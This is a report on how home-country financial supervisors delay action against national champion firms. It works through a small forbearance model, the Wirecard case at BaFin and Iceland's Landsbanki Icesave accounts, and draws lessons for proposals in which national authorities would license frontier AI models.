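# Home-Country Supervisors and National Champions in Finance, and What the Record Says About AI Licensing

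## What home supervision and forbearance are, and why they matter for AI licensing

In financial supervision, a public authority, either a central bank or a separate agency, oversees individual banks, insurers and other financial firms. A firm may do business in dozens of countries, but the home supervisor, the authority in the country where the firm has its head office, has the main responsibility for it. The authority in any other country where the firm operates is a host supervisor. Governments often want the firms their own supervisors oversee to succeed, because a big bank employs many people, pays a lot of tax and carries the country's name abroad. A firm whose success a government treats as a national interest is a national champion.

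Several proposals for governing advanced AI would give national authorities a similar role over the AI companies in their territory. Financial regulators have worked under this arrangement for decades, sometimes with disastrous results.

### What a supervisor does

The Basel Committee (2024), a group of central banks and supervisors, publishes 29 Core Principles that serve as the international benchmark for bank supervision. A bank needs a licence before it may take deposits from the public, and the licensing authority can refuse one after examining the bank's owners, managers, business plan and financial backing. Once the bank opens, the supervisor reads its regular reports, inspects its offices and assesses how risky it is. Some supervisors express that assessment as a rating on a fixed scale. The supervisor can require a risky bank to hold more capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs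 losses before depositors lose anything. If the problems continue, the supervisor can order the bank to change course, restrict its dividends, replace its managers, fine it and finally revoke its licence.

Supervision is separate from writing the rules, though the same agency often does both. Beck, Silva-Buston and Wagner define regulation as the rules and laws that govern financial institutions, and supervision as monitoring and examining them to check whether they comply and operate safely. Supervision leaves more room for judgment. Under the Core Principles, a supervisor can act against practices it considers unsafe even if the bank has broken no rule. How far that judgment should reach past the written rules is unsettled in the United States. Tarullo (2026), a former Federal Reserve governor, observes that capital and liquidity rules already reflect the banking agencies' view of how safe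 a bank should be, and that the agencies have said only in general terms how supervision should fit with those rules.

Much of this work is confidential, so outsiders rarely know when a supervisor has been lenient with a firm. The Core Principles try to prevent such leniency by putting the safety and soundness of banks above any other duty a supervisor may have, and by ruling out government or industry interference that would compromise supervisors' independence. The Committee also recognises that governments do interfere, and it lists orders to be lenient with borrowers or banks in a downturn among the policies that may hinder supervision.

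### Who supervises a bank abroad

The division of work between home and host supervisors goes back to a 1975 agreement, the Concordat, which the Basel Committee rewrote in 1983 as *Principles for the Supervision of Banks' Foreign Establishments*. Its rationale is that a bank can look healthy in one country while losing heavily in another, so someone has to examine its business worldwide, and the supervisor in the country of its head office is best placed to do it.

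How much the host supervises depends on the legal form of the foreign operation. A branch is legally part of the parent bank, so its solvency is the parent's solvency. The home supervisor therefore leads on solvency, while the host normally leads on liquidity, meaning whether the branch can make its payments when due. The Icelandic bank Landsbanki offered its Icesave savings accounts in Britain and the Netherlands through branches. A subsidiary is a separate local company. The host supervises it much as it would a local bank, and the home supervisor watches for damage the subsidiary could do to the parent.

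The 1983 text also gave hosts a defence. If a host thought a foreign bank's home supervision was inadequate, it was to discourage the bank from operating on its territory, forbid it from doing so if the law allowed, or impose conditions on its operations.

Inside the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), most of that defence is gone. A firm licensed in one member country has a passport, the right to operate in all the others without a new licence. The home authorities alone decide whether to grant the passport, according to *Passporting and supervision of branches* from the European Banking Authority, an EU agency. A bank that wants to open a branch in another member country starts by notifying its home authority, according to gov.ie's *Passporting for Credit Institutions*. The EU's Capital Requirements Directive, in its title on *Prudential Supervision*, makes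 the home authority responsible for the bank's activities in other member states and bars host countries from restricting a bank because its licence comes from elsewhere in the Union. The passport spares a bank some thirty licence applications, but it also extends one country's lenient licensing decision to all the others.

### Why the home country may wait too long

If a large bank gets into trouble, closing it immediately puts head-office jobs, tax revenue and prestige at risk in its home country, and the home supervisor will have to explain itself to ministers. If the supervisor waits, the bank may recover. If it does not, the loss will be larger, but part of it will fall on depositors and borrowers abroad, to whom the home supervisor does not answer. Foreign authorities are badly placed to object because they see only the local part of the business and depend on the home supervisor for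 information about the rest. In its guidance on sharing information, the Basel Committee advises the two sides to build mutual trust, which is hardest to keep when a bank is failing. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025), a research centre at the London School of Economics, attributes both difficulties to supervisors having national mandates while the largest banks operate globally.

*Supervising Cross-Border Banks* (Beck, Todorov and Wagner, 2014) puts the argument into a small model, and this example uses its numbers. A bank has assets of 100, funded by 90 from depositors and 10 from shareholders. The supervisor can close the bank today and recover the full 100. If the supervisor lets it continue, the assets will be worth 108.5 if the bank survives and nothing if it fails, and failure will do another 50 of damage to the economy around it. All the shareholders and borrowers are at home, but half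 the deposits came from abroad. Suppose the chance of survival is 93.5%.

| Who gains or loses | Close now | Keep open (expected value) |
|---|---|---|
| Depositors at home | 45.0 | 42.1 |
| Shareholders at home | 10.0 | 17.3 |
| Damage to the home economy | 0 | −3.3 |
| **Home country in total** | **55.0** | **56.1** |
| Depositors abroad | 45.0 | 42.1 |
| **All countries together** | **100.0** | **98.2** |

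Closing the bank is right for all countries together but a mistake for the home country alone, because the shareholders' possible gain stays at home while half of the depositors' expected loss falls abroad. The supervisor in this example is competent, honest and fully informed, but it counts only the gains and losses of its own residents.

With these parameters, a supervisor that weighed everyone's interests would close any bank whose chance of survival fell below 94.6%. One that weighed only its own country's interests would wait until the chance fell below 92.5%, tolerating a risk of failure about 40% higher. The table leaves out jobs, tax and prestige. Including them would widen the gap where closure would move business to a competitor in another country, because the home country would lose something that the world as a whole would not.

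The result depends on who repays the depositors and who owns the bank. If the home country's deposit insurance had to repay the foreign depositors in full, the home total for keeping the bank open would fall to about 53.2, and closing would be right for the home country too. Foreign shareholders have the opposite effect from foreign depositors. With half the shares abroad and everything else at home, the supervisor becomes too strict and closes banks with a survival chance as high as 97%, since foreigners would collect much of the gain from a recovery. If the foreign proportions of deposits, lending and ownership are all equal, the distortion disappears. The dangerous mix is domestic owners with foreign depositors or borrowers, which many national champions have as they expand abroad.

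Beck and colleagues then looked for the pattern in 55 banks from 15 countries in which authorities intervened between 2007 and 2009. They measured lateness by the price of insurance against the bank's default three days before the intervention, since a higher price meant that the supervisor had let the bank deteriorate further before acting. As the model predicts, each extra percentage point of foreign deposits or lending was associated with a price roughly 0.8 to 1.3% higher, and each extra point of foreign ownership with a price 0.8 to 1% lower. The evidence is still thin, because the sample is small, it covers a single crisis, and the relationships became statistically significant only after adjustment for other features of the banks. Three of the four most delayed interventions were in the big Icelandic banks, which fit the theory well. The fourth was in Washington Mutual, an overwhelmingly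 domestic American lender that doesn't fit it, which shows that supervisors can also be late for reasons unrelated to foreigners.

One remedy would be to move supervision above the national level. Beck and Wagner (2014), in *Supranational Supervision*, find this more likely to be worthwhile where a bank's failure does a lot of harm across borders and where the countries involved are similar, though one condition can hold without the other.

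### Forbearance, capture and home bias

Forbearance is a supervisor's choice not to apply, or to delay applying, a rule or sanction that the facts call for. It should appear in the record as a gap between the day the supervisor learned of a problem and the day it acted. A supervisor that never found the problem has not exercised forbearance, because it made no choice. Forbearance is not always wrong. *Should Bank Supervisors in Developing Countries Exercise More or Less Forbearance?* associates it with costlier financial crises, but warns that closing weak banks too eagerly could bring on a collapse that patience would have avoided. Forbearance can also be entirely domestic. Lai and Ye (2017), in *How Does the Market View Bank Regulatory Capital Forbearance Policies?*, describe the American deposit insurer as lax in closing insolvent institutions during the subprime crisis.

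Supervisory capture occurs when a supervisor serves the interests or shares the outlook of the firms it oversees. Bribery is the crude form. More common signs are officials who accept a firm's account without checking it, soften their inspectors' findings after a call from the chief executive, or expect their next job to be at the firm. Both foreign and domestic firms can capture a supervisor.

Home bias is treating a firm more leniently because it is domestic. A single lenient decision cannot prove it, since the supervisor may be lenient with every firm. Proof requires comparing the decision with how the same supervisor treated a foreign firm with the same fault, or with how a second supervisor with no national stake judged the same firm on the same facts. Few cases allow either comparison, so part of the evidence has to come from statistical studies of many banks.

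### Four explanations of a failure

A supervisor may fail to stop a firm for reasons other than favouritism. The International Monetary Fund's *It's Hip to Be Square* (2010) separates the ability to act, which takes legal authority, resources and organisation, from the will to act. The IMF staff note behind that distinction, *The Making of Good Supervision*, adds that supervisors need a relationship with industry that avoids capture. *Financial Stability Needs Supervisors With the Ability and Will to Act* (Adrian, Melo and colleagues, 2023) returned to the distinction after that year's bank failures. Ability and will each cover two of the explanations that matter here.

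A supervisor protects a firm when it could act but holds back because it, or the government behind it, wants the firm to prosper. Evidence of protection would include letters from ministers, internal notes about the firm's importance to the country, or harsher treatment of the firm's critics than of the firm. A supervisor may also knowingly hold back because it fears that public action might start a run on the bank and spread to others. In that case, one would expect the supervisor to work urgently in private while appearing calm in public, and to be just as cautious with a foreign-owned bank of equal size.

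A supervisor that lacks capacity has too few people, people with the wrong skills, or poor information. It misses problems, and is likely to miss them at obscure firms as well as famous ones. A supervisor that lacks legal powers sees the problem and wants to act, but the law gives it no authority over that part of the business or no sanction strong enough to matter. The evidence of such a gap is usually requests for new powers and disputes between agencies over jurisdiction.

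The explanations can combine. *Bank Capital Forbearance* (Martynova, Perotti and Suarez, 2019) shows how forbearance can arise without favouritism. A supervisor with limited capacity, facing a large public bill for any rescue, cannot convincingly threaten to intervene. Weak banks then have less reason to raise capital themselves, and the supervisor ends up tolerating them. Fortis, a bank based in Belgium and the Netherlands, joined the takeover of the Dutch bank ABN Amro in 2007 with official permission, although it already had solvency problems. Beck and colleagues see signs of capture in Belgium and of poor communication between Belgian and Dutch supervisors, so the decision may have involved both a lack of will and a lack of information. A government can also protect a favoured firm by deliberately keeping its supervisor short of staff or powers.

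### The question for AI

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Under some proposals, national authorities would license these models, or the large computing jobs ("training runs") that produce them, according to an international standard. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions and leave the companies to domestic regulators. Participating countries could refuse imports that contain AI from uncertified jurisdictions and stop selling those jurisdictions advanced chips. Part of the appeal is secrecy, since a state with leading laboratories would not have to open them to international inspectors. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes national regimes that might in time require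 a regulator's approval before each frontier training run. An international agency, modelled on the one for atomic energy, would harmonise the regimes and monitor compliance, eventually perhaps by auditing data centres itself. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) draws directly on banking to propose a shared scheme for reporting risks inside AI companies. Each country's own bodies would run the scheme, as national supervisors apply the Basel standards. It would begin as a voluntary pilot and would not license anything.

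The fear is that national authorities would approve whatever their own developers build, without a review that could end in refusal. Parts of this fear appear even in the proposals. Trager and colleagues expect country-by-country regulation to be inadequate in some jurisdictions, and Belfield writes that states would want assurance that others were not undercutting the common standard. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, offers a motive, which is that governments that believe they are in a race for AI dominance give up safety oversight to win it. Mehta notes that the American government's AI testing centre took on a narrower, innovation-first role in 2025, which any duty to report safety problems would have to contend with. In finance terms, the licensing authority would be a home supervisor and the developer a national champion, and much of the harm from a wrongly approved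 model could fall abroad. An authority might also approve everything because it lacked the staff to test anything. Its approvals would mean just as little, but more staff could fix that problem, whereas they would do little to stop an authority from protecting its own developers.

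## Germany: BaFin and Wirecard

Wirecard was a German payments company that joined the country's main share index and collapsed in June 2020, after admitting that €1.9 billion of its reported cash probably did not exist. The Federal Financial Supervisory Authority, known as BaFin, oversees banks, insurers and securities markets in Germany. It filed a criminal complaint against two journalists who had reported on Wirecard, and almost fourteen months later it filed one against the company.

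Much of what outsiders know about the supervisors' conduct comes from the *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020) by the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU agency for securities markets. ESMA's reviewers saw internal files.

### The business and its missing middle

When a customer pays an online shop by card, a licensed firm called an acquirer settles the payment and passes the money to the shop for a fee. Wirecard owned a bank that did this in Europe. Wirecard said it lacked the licences to do so outside the EU, so it relied on local partners there. It booked the whole fee as its own revenue and the partner's share as a cost. It also promised to cover the partners' losses, and said it backed those promises partly with cash that trustees held in escrow accounts. Much of the revenue and cash therefore depended on third parties in places such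 as Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines, where outsiders would struggle to check either.

Wirecard's reported revenue rose from €272 million in 2010 to €2.0 billion in 2018, and its reported annual profit rose from €54 million to €347 million. In September 2018, with its share price about five times its 2016 low, the company entered the DAX, the index of Germany's 30 leading listed companies. The Financial Times later published internal documents indicating that three partners had supplied about 95% of Wirecard's operating earnings in 2016.

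### Who could do what

EU law makes a listed company's home country responsible for checking its accounts, and Germany had split that job between the Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel (FREP) and BaFin. FREP, a private association founded in 2005, examined accounts first. Companies took part voluntarily, and FREP relied on information from their managers. BaFin could ask FREP to examine particular accounts, but it could not tell FREP how to do so, how many people to use or when to finish. If a company refused to cooperate or rejected FREP's findings, BaFin carried out its own examination.

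This seems to have worked tolerably well for ordinary accounting errors. In fifteen years FREP carried out 1,537 examinations and met 33 refusals. Companies disputed its findings in 68 cases, and BaFin also found an error in about four-fifths of those.

BaFin could take over an examination in progress only if it had "substantial doubts" about how FREP was conducting it or about the result. BaFin read the threshold as very high, citing legal commentary that reserved the power for exceptional cases or obvious and gross errors. It had used the power several times, always after FREP had finished. To form such doubts earlier, BaFin needed to know what FREP was doing, but FREP considered itself bound by confidentiality and gave only brief updates at quarterly meetings. The two bodies disagreed about whether FREP had to report before it finished. The German parliament's research service sided with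 BaFin on 2 July 2020, a week after Wirecard filed for insolvency.

BaFin and FREP also disagreed about how to handle suspected fraud. At a meeting in October 2015 they accepted that their procedure was not designed to fully investigate suspected crimes. FREP concluded that investigating fraud was outside its job, while BaFin maintained that FREP still had to examine such cases. FREP later argued that if BaFin suspected fraud, it could have taken over on the ground that FREP was not equipped to investigate it. A working group of German law professors supported that reading, but BaFin saw no legal basis for it. Both bodies had to notify prosecutors if an examination produced facts suggesting a crime, but neither thought it had such facts about Wirecard's accounts until June 2020.

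Within the Wirecard group, BaFin's banking supervisors oversaw only Wirecard Bank. They would have had to supervise the whole group if its parent had counted as a financial holding company, roughly one whose subsidiaries are mainly financial firms. The question came up in 2018, when the bank sought approval for a restructuring that would place it directly under the parent. BaFin handled the application with the Bundesbank (Germany's central bank) and the European Central Bank (ECB). In December it sent the ECB a draft decision that supported the restructuring and concluded that Wirecard was not a financial holding company. The restructuring was approved in January 2019.

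Anti-money-laundering supervision was even more confused. In February 2020, the district government of Lower Bavaria told BaFin that it considered itself the competent authority for Wirecard. On the day Wirecard filed for insolvency, the Bavarian state government took the opposite view.

### Allegations from 2015 to 2018

In April 2015 the Financial Times blog FT Alphaville began a series called "House of Wirecard" about inconsistencies in the company's accounts. In one article, the blog asked why Wirecard was paying more than €300 million for a group of Indian payment businesses. Their key assets had been valued at €46 million a year earlier.

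In February 2016 a research outfit called Zatarra accused Wirecard of fraud, corruption and money laundering. BaFin responded the next month by investigating traders who had sold the shares short. Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. That gives them a reason to dig for fraud at overvalued companies, but also a reason to spread false rumours, which is what BaFin suspected here. BaFin also asked FREP in April to put Wirecard in its pool of higher-risk companies, and in May it passed on a magazine article about the allegations.

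FREP was already examining Wirecard's 2014 accounts, which it had selected by routine rotation, when a whistle-blower wrote to it in September 2016. The whistle-blower said that the group accounts showed money owed to and by the acquiring business that did not seem to appear in the subsidiaries' own books. FREP closed the examination in December without finding an error. ESMA later judged that FREP should have looked harder at these balances from the start, tested the allegations more thoroughly and been more sceptical.

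Manager Magazin, a German business monthly, described the same puzzle in February 2017. BaFin sent the article to FREP the next day and asked whether the closed examination had covered the issue. FREP contacted Wirecard, which supplied a press release, two short analyst notes and a breakdown of the balances. Five days after receiving the article, FREP decided there were no sufficiently concrete signs of wrongdoing, although its internal paper recorded that an item of €250 million remained unexplained. BaFin accepted the answer. According to an internal BaFin memo, accounts that failed to present Wirecard's business intelligibly broke no accounting rule, because no legal standard required them to do so.

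Neither BaFin nor FREP had the accounts for 2015, 2016 or 2017 examined until after the collapse had begun. This was partly because the most detailed evidence was appearing in a British newspaper, while FREP's media committee read German newspapers and magazines and BaFin's daily press digest included foreign publications only in exceptional cases.

### The short-selling ban and the complaint against journalists

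On 28 January 2019 an anonymous whistle-blower sent BaFin a preliminary report by Rajah & Tann, a Singapore law firm that Wirecard had hired to investigate its operations there. Two days later the Financial Times reported on suspected forged and backdated contracts in Singapore. It published further articles on 1 and 7 February, and Wirecard's shares fell sharply.

BaFin took four steps within three weeks. It opened an investigation into market manipulation by short sellers, contacted the Singapore authorities about the suspicious contracts and asked FREP to examine Wirecard's accounts for the first half of 2018. Then, on 18 February, it banned investors from opening or enlarging net short positions in Wirecard for two months. BaFin had never imposed such a ban on a single company's shares.

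Wirecard had told Munich prosecutors that people were trying to extort money from it by threatening more negative press coverage, and the prosecutors had passed this on to BaFin. BaFin said the short-selling ban was meant to protect confidence in the market. The Bundesbank, which BaFin consulted, did not think the evidence supported a ban, but ESMA issued a favourable opinion. European rules give ESMA only 24 hours to issue an opinion, and it depended on BaFin for the facts. ESMA's 2020 peer review covered only the supervision of accounts, so it did not assess the ban or ESMA's part in it.

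The ban also misled FREP, the body that was supposed to be checking the accounts. FREP took it as a possible sign that BaFin had information disproving the allegations, which BaFin later said was a misunderstanding. BaFin had also not given FREP the Rajah & Tann report, because it believed confidentiality law required the whistle-blower's consent. ESMA questioned why that should prevent BaFin from passing on material from an anonymous source. FREP eventually got the report from Wirecard itself in mid-2019.

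On 10 April 2019 BaFin filed a criminal complaint with Munich prosecutors against several traders and two Financial Times journalists, on suspicion of market manipulation. Five days later it fined Wirecard €1.52 million for publishing financial reports late. The prosecutors dropped their investigation of the journalists in September 2020, after Wirecard had collapsed.

### The special audit and the insolvency

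FREP's examination moved slowly. It sent its first questions to Wirecard six weeks after BaFin's request, and Wirecard answered two rounds of questions in instalments until July. One examiner did most of the work. Meanwhile, the Financial Times had turned from reporting on Singapore to the much larger partner business, and its articles in March and April questioned whether that business's revenue and customers existed. FREP and BaFin did not extend the examination to the partner business until the end of October.

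By then the newspaper had published documents listing 34 customers for whom Al Alam, the partner in Dubai, had supposedly processed payments. Eight had gone out of business before the supposed payments, and fifteen told reporters they had never heard of Al Alam. Wirecard's boards hired the accounting firm KPMG for a special audit, with up to 40 staff and a budget of about €10 million according to press reports. FREP waited for the result. BaFin saw nothing wrong with this, because KPMG was devoting far more resources to the audit than either supervisor could. In November BaFin told the finance ministry that critical research by an analyst firm contained no new specific evidence of accounting violations.

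KPMG's report came out on 28 April 2020. KPMG could not confirm whether the partner revenue existed. It had verified payments of €85 million from two partners, but Wirecard could not produce the trustees' bank statements for a balance of €1 billion. Wirecard nevertheless announced that KPMG had found no incriminating evidence. The next day, BaFin began a market manipulation probe into that statement. It also demanded a written progress report from FREP, which it had not done during any examination since FREP was founded. FREP listed the areas it had examined and the documents it had received. It said a provisional finding of error would probably come in July, but BaFin still had no substantial doubts.

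On 2 June, BaFin filed a complaint against Wirecard over its announcements, and prosecutors searched the company's offices on 5 June. On 16 June the auditor EY, which had approved the accounts for 2016, 2017 and 2018, told Wirecard that confirmations for €1.9 billion in trustee accounts were forgeries. Wirecard said on 22 June that the money probably did not exist, and it filed for insolvency three days later. Jones and O'Donnell (2020) reported that prosecutors suspected its executives of defrauding creditors of €3.2 billion.

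### ESMA's verdict

The European Commission asked ESMA to establish what the German authorities had done. A committee of ESMA staff and experts from national supervisors conducted the review. ESMA's board, in which the national supervisors vote, adopted it in November 2020. The year before, the board of the European Banking Authority had voted down a finding against Danske Bank's supervisors. The review's ratings for the Wirecard case were as follows.

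| Area | FREP | BaFin |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and expertise | Fully met expectations | Fully met expectations |
| Independence | Fully | Partially |
| Choosing accounts to examine, 2015–2018 | Partially | Largely |
| Choosing accounts to examine, 2019–2020 | Fully | Fully |
| Conduct of examinations, 2015–2018 | Partially | Not applicable |
| Conduct of examinations, 2019–2020 | Largely | Largely |

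ESMA gives the mark "partially" for severe deficiencies that leave some material risks unaddressed. BaFin received this mark for independence, on two grounds.

The finance ministry oversees BaFin and appoints the members of its executive board on renewable eight-year contracts. Between 2016 and 2020 BaFin sent the ministry at least 17 reports on Wirecard, 14 of them in the last two years, and acknowledged that this level of reporting was unprecedented. Some reports described actions that BaFin had not yet taken, which gave the ministry a chance to object. ESMA thought this heightened the risk of influence, but found no concrete evidence that the ministry had influenced BaFin's actions.

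The timeline is, if anything, mildly favourable to the ministry. According to it, BaFin told the ministry about the short-selling ban the day after imposing it, and reported on the complaint against the journalists five days after filing it. But ESMA did not receive a full list of telephone calls or any account of what was said in them, so it could not have detected an informal instruction.

The other ground was share trading by BaFin's staff. Some members of its market abuse team, who had access to inside information, traded Wirecard shares or derivatives between 2018 and the first half of 2020. BaFin said they were a very small proportion of the team and that superiors had checked every trade. However, it kept no current record of its employees' shareholdings, so it could not say whether the people supervising Wirecard's accounts held shares in the company. In January 2021 BaFin reported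 one employee to prosecutors on suspicion of insider trading.

ESMA's favourable mark for resources meant only that both bodies had enough qualified people for the normal enforcement of accounting rules, not that either could conduct a forensic investigation. BaFin said it had neither the staff nor the budgetary freedom to do one. ESMA also found gaps in the law. BaFin had wide powers to question anybody and search premises in market abuse cases, but according to an expert opinion it could not use them to enforce accounting rules. In accounting cases it could demand information from the company, its staff and its auditors, but not from the banks that supposedly held the cash.

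Both authorities objected that ESMA had judged them with hindsight. ESMA had tried to avoid this but admitted that it could not do so entirely. ESMA's chair, Maijoor (2020), also warned the European Parliament in an *Introductory statement* against drawing conclusions about German supervision as a whole from one company.

### The chancellor and the parliamentary inquiry

The German government had promoted Wirecard abroad during these examinations. In September 2019 Chancellor Angela Merkel raised the company's planned purchase of a Chinese payments firm during an official visit to Beijing. Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg, a former minister whose consultancy worked for Wirecard, had told Merkel about the plan shortly before the trip. By then BaFin had been investigating trading in the shares for seven months and FREP was examining the accounts.

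The Bundestag, the German parliament, set up a committee of inquiry in October 2020. Merkel testified that there had been no reason at the time to expect serious irregularities at Wirecard and that the company had received no special treatment. Lobbying for a domestic company on foreign trips is ordinary work for a head of government. Her lobbying for Wirecard shows that the government treated it as a national champion, and BaFin's officials could read about the lobbying in the newspapers, but it is not evidence that anyone pressured BaFin.

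The committee reported in June 2021. The majority, from the governing Christian Democrats and Social Democrats, criticised the supervisors but mainly blamed Wirecard's managers and EY. Three opposition parties, the Free Democrats, the Greens and the Left, wrote a joint dissent. They described a collective failure of supervision, held the finance minister, Olaf Scholz, politically responsible for BaFin's part in it, and blamed a longing for a German digital champion. Both sides had a political stake in their conclusions, because a general election was three months away and Scholz was running for chancellor.

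### Home bias or institutional gaps

Academic commentary is also divided between the two explanations. A working paper from LUISS, a university in Rome, treats BaFin's role as a case of home bias. A study by the Frankfurt research institute SAFE puts more weight on institutional gaps.

The gaps better explain why nobody in authority discovered that the money was missing. FREP had to take the company's word. BaFin could not check with the banks, could not easily see FREP's work and had decided that the parent company fell outside banking supervision. Even KPMG, with a far larger team than either supervisor, could not establish whether the revenue was real. ESMA thought wider powers would have made an earlier referral to prosecutors more likely, but not certain. A foreign-owned company with the same structure and equally determined managers might well have deceived FREP and BaFin for as long.

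They explain much less about what BaFin did in February and April 2019. BaFin says it needed specific indications, beyond press reports, before it could report Wirecard to prosecutors, yet it had held the Rajah & Tann report since January. Its weak accounting powers are not much of an explanation either, because the rules on market manipulation cover companies that mislead investors as well as traders who spread rumours. BaFin used those rules against Wirecard's critics in April 2019 but not against Wirecard itself until June 2020. It therefore treated the critics more harshly than the firm, which is one of the signs of protection.

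Some of BaFin's other actions suggest that it was not determined to shield Wirecard. In 2016 it asked FREP to treat the company as a risk, in 2017 it queried the Manager Magazin allegations, and three days before the ban it requested an examination. It also told prosecutors about the Financial Times articles. Fear of a wider collapse is another possible motive, since BaFin cited confidence in the market, but it showed little urgency in private. It let FREP's examination run for more than a year before asking for a written account of it.

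The evidence fits a shared outlook better than an order from above. Officials seem to have believed that foreign speculators were attacking a successful German company, and to have read each new allegation in that light. FREP came close to describing this outlook when it defended its choices in its reply to ESMA by pointing out that Wirecard was widely regarded as a "flagship" of German financial technology. This would be a mild form of supervisory capture. It is harder to establish whether it was also home bias, because BaFin was not dealing with a comparable foreign company. The nearest comparison is with Singapore, where police searched Wirecard's offices on 8 February 2019, ten days before BaFin's ban. Munich prosecutors had declined to investigate the company that same week on the ground that any misconduct had taken place outside Germany. But the suspected forgeries had happened in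 Singapore, so its police had jurisdiction that the Germans could plausibly say they lacked.

### Reforms, liability and the trial

BaFin's president, Felix Hufeld, lost his post in January 2021. A law passed later that year abolished the two-tier system. FREP stopped work at the end of 2021, and BaFin now examines accounts itself. In its follow-up review, ESMA (2024) found that BaFin had wider investigative powers, exchanged information more freely and applied a conflict-of-interest regime to all its staff. BaFin and the government had also put their principles of cooperation in writing.

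Two of ESMA's criticisms remained, both about independence. According to Börsen-Zeitung's *Grounds for a gentle rebuke*, ESMA still wanted more distance between BaFin and the German government, and stricter disclosure of staff dealings in securities. The newspaper expected no consequences from either criticism. Germany has fixed the gaps in BaFin's powers more thoroughly than the relationship with the government that caused the suspicion of favouritism, perhaps because a government gives up less by strengthening its supervisor than by no longer receiving the supervisor's reports.

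Investors who sued BaFin have not succeeded. A Frankfurt appeal court ruled against them in 2023, and the Federal Court of Justice refused to reopen the matter in January 2024. Under German law, BaFin supervises only in the public interest, so investors who lose money through poor supervision normally cannot claim compensation. About 50,000 shareholders will probably get nothing from the insolvency either, according to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess in München* (2026).

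The criminal trial of Wirecard's former chief executive, Markus Braun, began in Munich in December 2022 and has taken more than 300 days in court. Braun denies wrongdoing and blames a fellow executive, Jan Marsalek, who fled in 2020 and remains a fugitive. dpa-AFX's *Wirecard-Prozess* (2026) reported that the judges found flaws in that account in September 2026 and that a long prison sentence now looks more likely. Prosecutors have yet to make their sentencing demands, and Braun wants a full day for his closing statement, according to Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026). The court plans to deliver its judgment on Braun and two co-defendants on 14 January 2027, Rhein-Zeitung's *Wirecard* (2026) reported on 3 December.

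## Iceland: Landsbanki and the Icesave accounts

Landsbanki was one of the three big banks in Iceland, a country of about 300,000 people. All three collapsed in the same week of October 2008. By then savers in Britain had £4.8 billion in Landsbanki's online Icesave accounts, and savers in the Netherlands had €1.7 billion. Landsbanki offered the accounts through branches, so Iceland's Financial Supervisory Authority (FME) remained the home supervisor. An Icelandic fund guaranteed the first €20,887 of each saver's money. Unlike Wirecard's failure, which mostly hurt people who had chosen to invest in the company, Landsbanki's threatened ordinary savers abroad. Those savers' own authorities had spent months trying to make the bank change course.

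Two investigations examined what the Icelandic authorities had done. In *Report on Banking Regulation and Supervision in Iceland*, Jännäri (2009), a former head of Finland's financial supervisor, assessed the country's supervisors under the terms of an IMF loan. The Special Investigation Commission (2010), which the Icelandic parliament set up, consisted of a Supreme Court judge, the parliamentary ombudsman and an economist from Yale. It had access to minutes, letters and recorded telephone calls, and it questioned ministers, officials and bankers.

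### How Icesave grew

Iceland's banks had paid for their expansion by borrowing from foreign banks and bond investors. In early 2006 rating agencies and analysts criticised them for relying too little on deposits, and Iceland had too few savers to make up the difference. Landsbanki therefore launched Icesave in London in October 2006. For most of 2007 it topped British tables of savings rates. After about three months Icesave held £774.5 million in 32,013 accounts, according to the Special Investigation Commission's *Deposits in Financial Institutions in Branches Abroad* (2010). A year later it had more than 131,000 accounts, and deposits peaked at £4.9 billion in January 2008.

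Landsbanki owned a British bank, Heritable, whose staff ran the accounts from day to day. It held the deposits in its own branch instead of at Heritable because British rules limited how much a bank could lend to any one borrower, including its parent. Landsbanki could move money from the branch to wherever the group needed it. It used much of the money to repay its older debts and to make new loans, many of which refinanced old loans.

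The three banks' assets grew from 100% of Iceland's annual output in 2004 to 923% at the end of 2007, according to IMF figures quoted in *Iceland's Failed Banks* (Flannery, 2009). Iceland's central bank could create krónur to help a bank in trouble, but not pounds. In mid-2007 its foreign currency reserves were worth £1.2 billion, while Landsbanki's London branch alone held £5.5 billion in deposits, including deposits from companies and public bodies.

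The guarantee fund was even weaker. The Special Investigation Commission's *The Depositors’ and Investors’ Guarantee Fund and Deposit Guarantees in general* found that the fund had about ISK 13 billion when the banks collapsed, less than 0.41% of all deposits. The FME itself calculated that the fund had guaranteed ISK 722 billion, so its assets covered less than 2% of its guarantees.

The duty to repay foreign savers, which should make a home country act sooner, was therefore weak in Iceland. The insurance was formally Icelandic, but it could not pay without the state's help, and Icelandic officials disagreed about whether the state had to provide it. In July 2008 Davíð Oddsson, who chaired the central bank's board of governors, told Landsbanki's two chief executives that there was no state guarantee unless a law provided one. If he was right, most of the loss from waiting would fall abroad.

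### What the FME knew about the banks

The FME had fewer than 25 employees in 1999, about 45 in 2007 and about 60 in 2009, roughly half of them in banking supervision. The combined assets of the three banks grew almost eightfold between 2003 and 2007. The banks hired away many of the FME's best people, and more than a quarter of its staff left in 2006. Supervised firms paid for the FME through a levy, and Jännäri found that their lobbying had held down its budget until 2007. This lobbying was therefore one reason the FME was short of staff.

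The government had also weakened its position in 2002, when it sold a controlling 45% stake in Landsbanki to an investor group called Samson instead of spreading the shares among many owners, as originally planned. The FME was unhappy with the sale and approved it only after long deliberation. The precedent made it harder for the FME to object when other investor groups took control of the other banks. Iceland also turned away at least one reputable foreign bank that wanted to enter the market, probably for protectionist reasons in Jännäri's view.

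By June 2008 the three banks had 23 borrowers, or groups of connected borrowers, that each owed one of the banks at least a tenth of that bank's capital. Most were holding companies that speculated in shares. The banks also lent people money to buy the banks' own shares and accepted those shares as security. If a bank's share price fell, these loans would go bad just as their security lost value and the bank found it harder to raise new capital.

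The FME knew about much of this. It had argued with the banks for years about which borrowers they should count as connected, since owners used webs of holding companies to hide the links. In autumn 2007 it inspected the lending of the six largest banks and concluded that the loans were fairly good but the controls were poor. It asked for improvements and planned to return a year later, but by then the three largest had failed. It did not tell the central bank who the biggest borrowers were, citing banking secrecy, and the central bank seems to have been surprised by the names at the height of the crisis.

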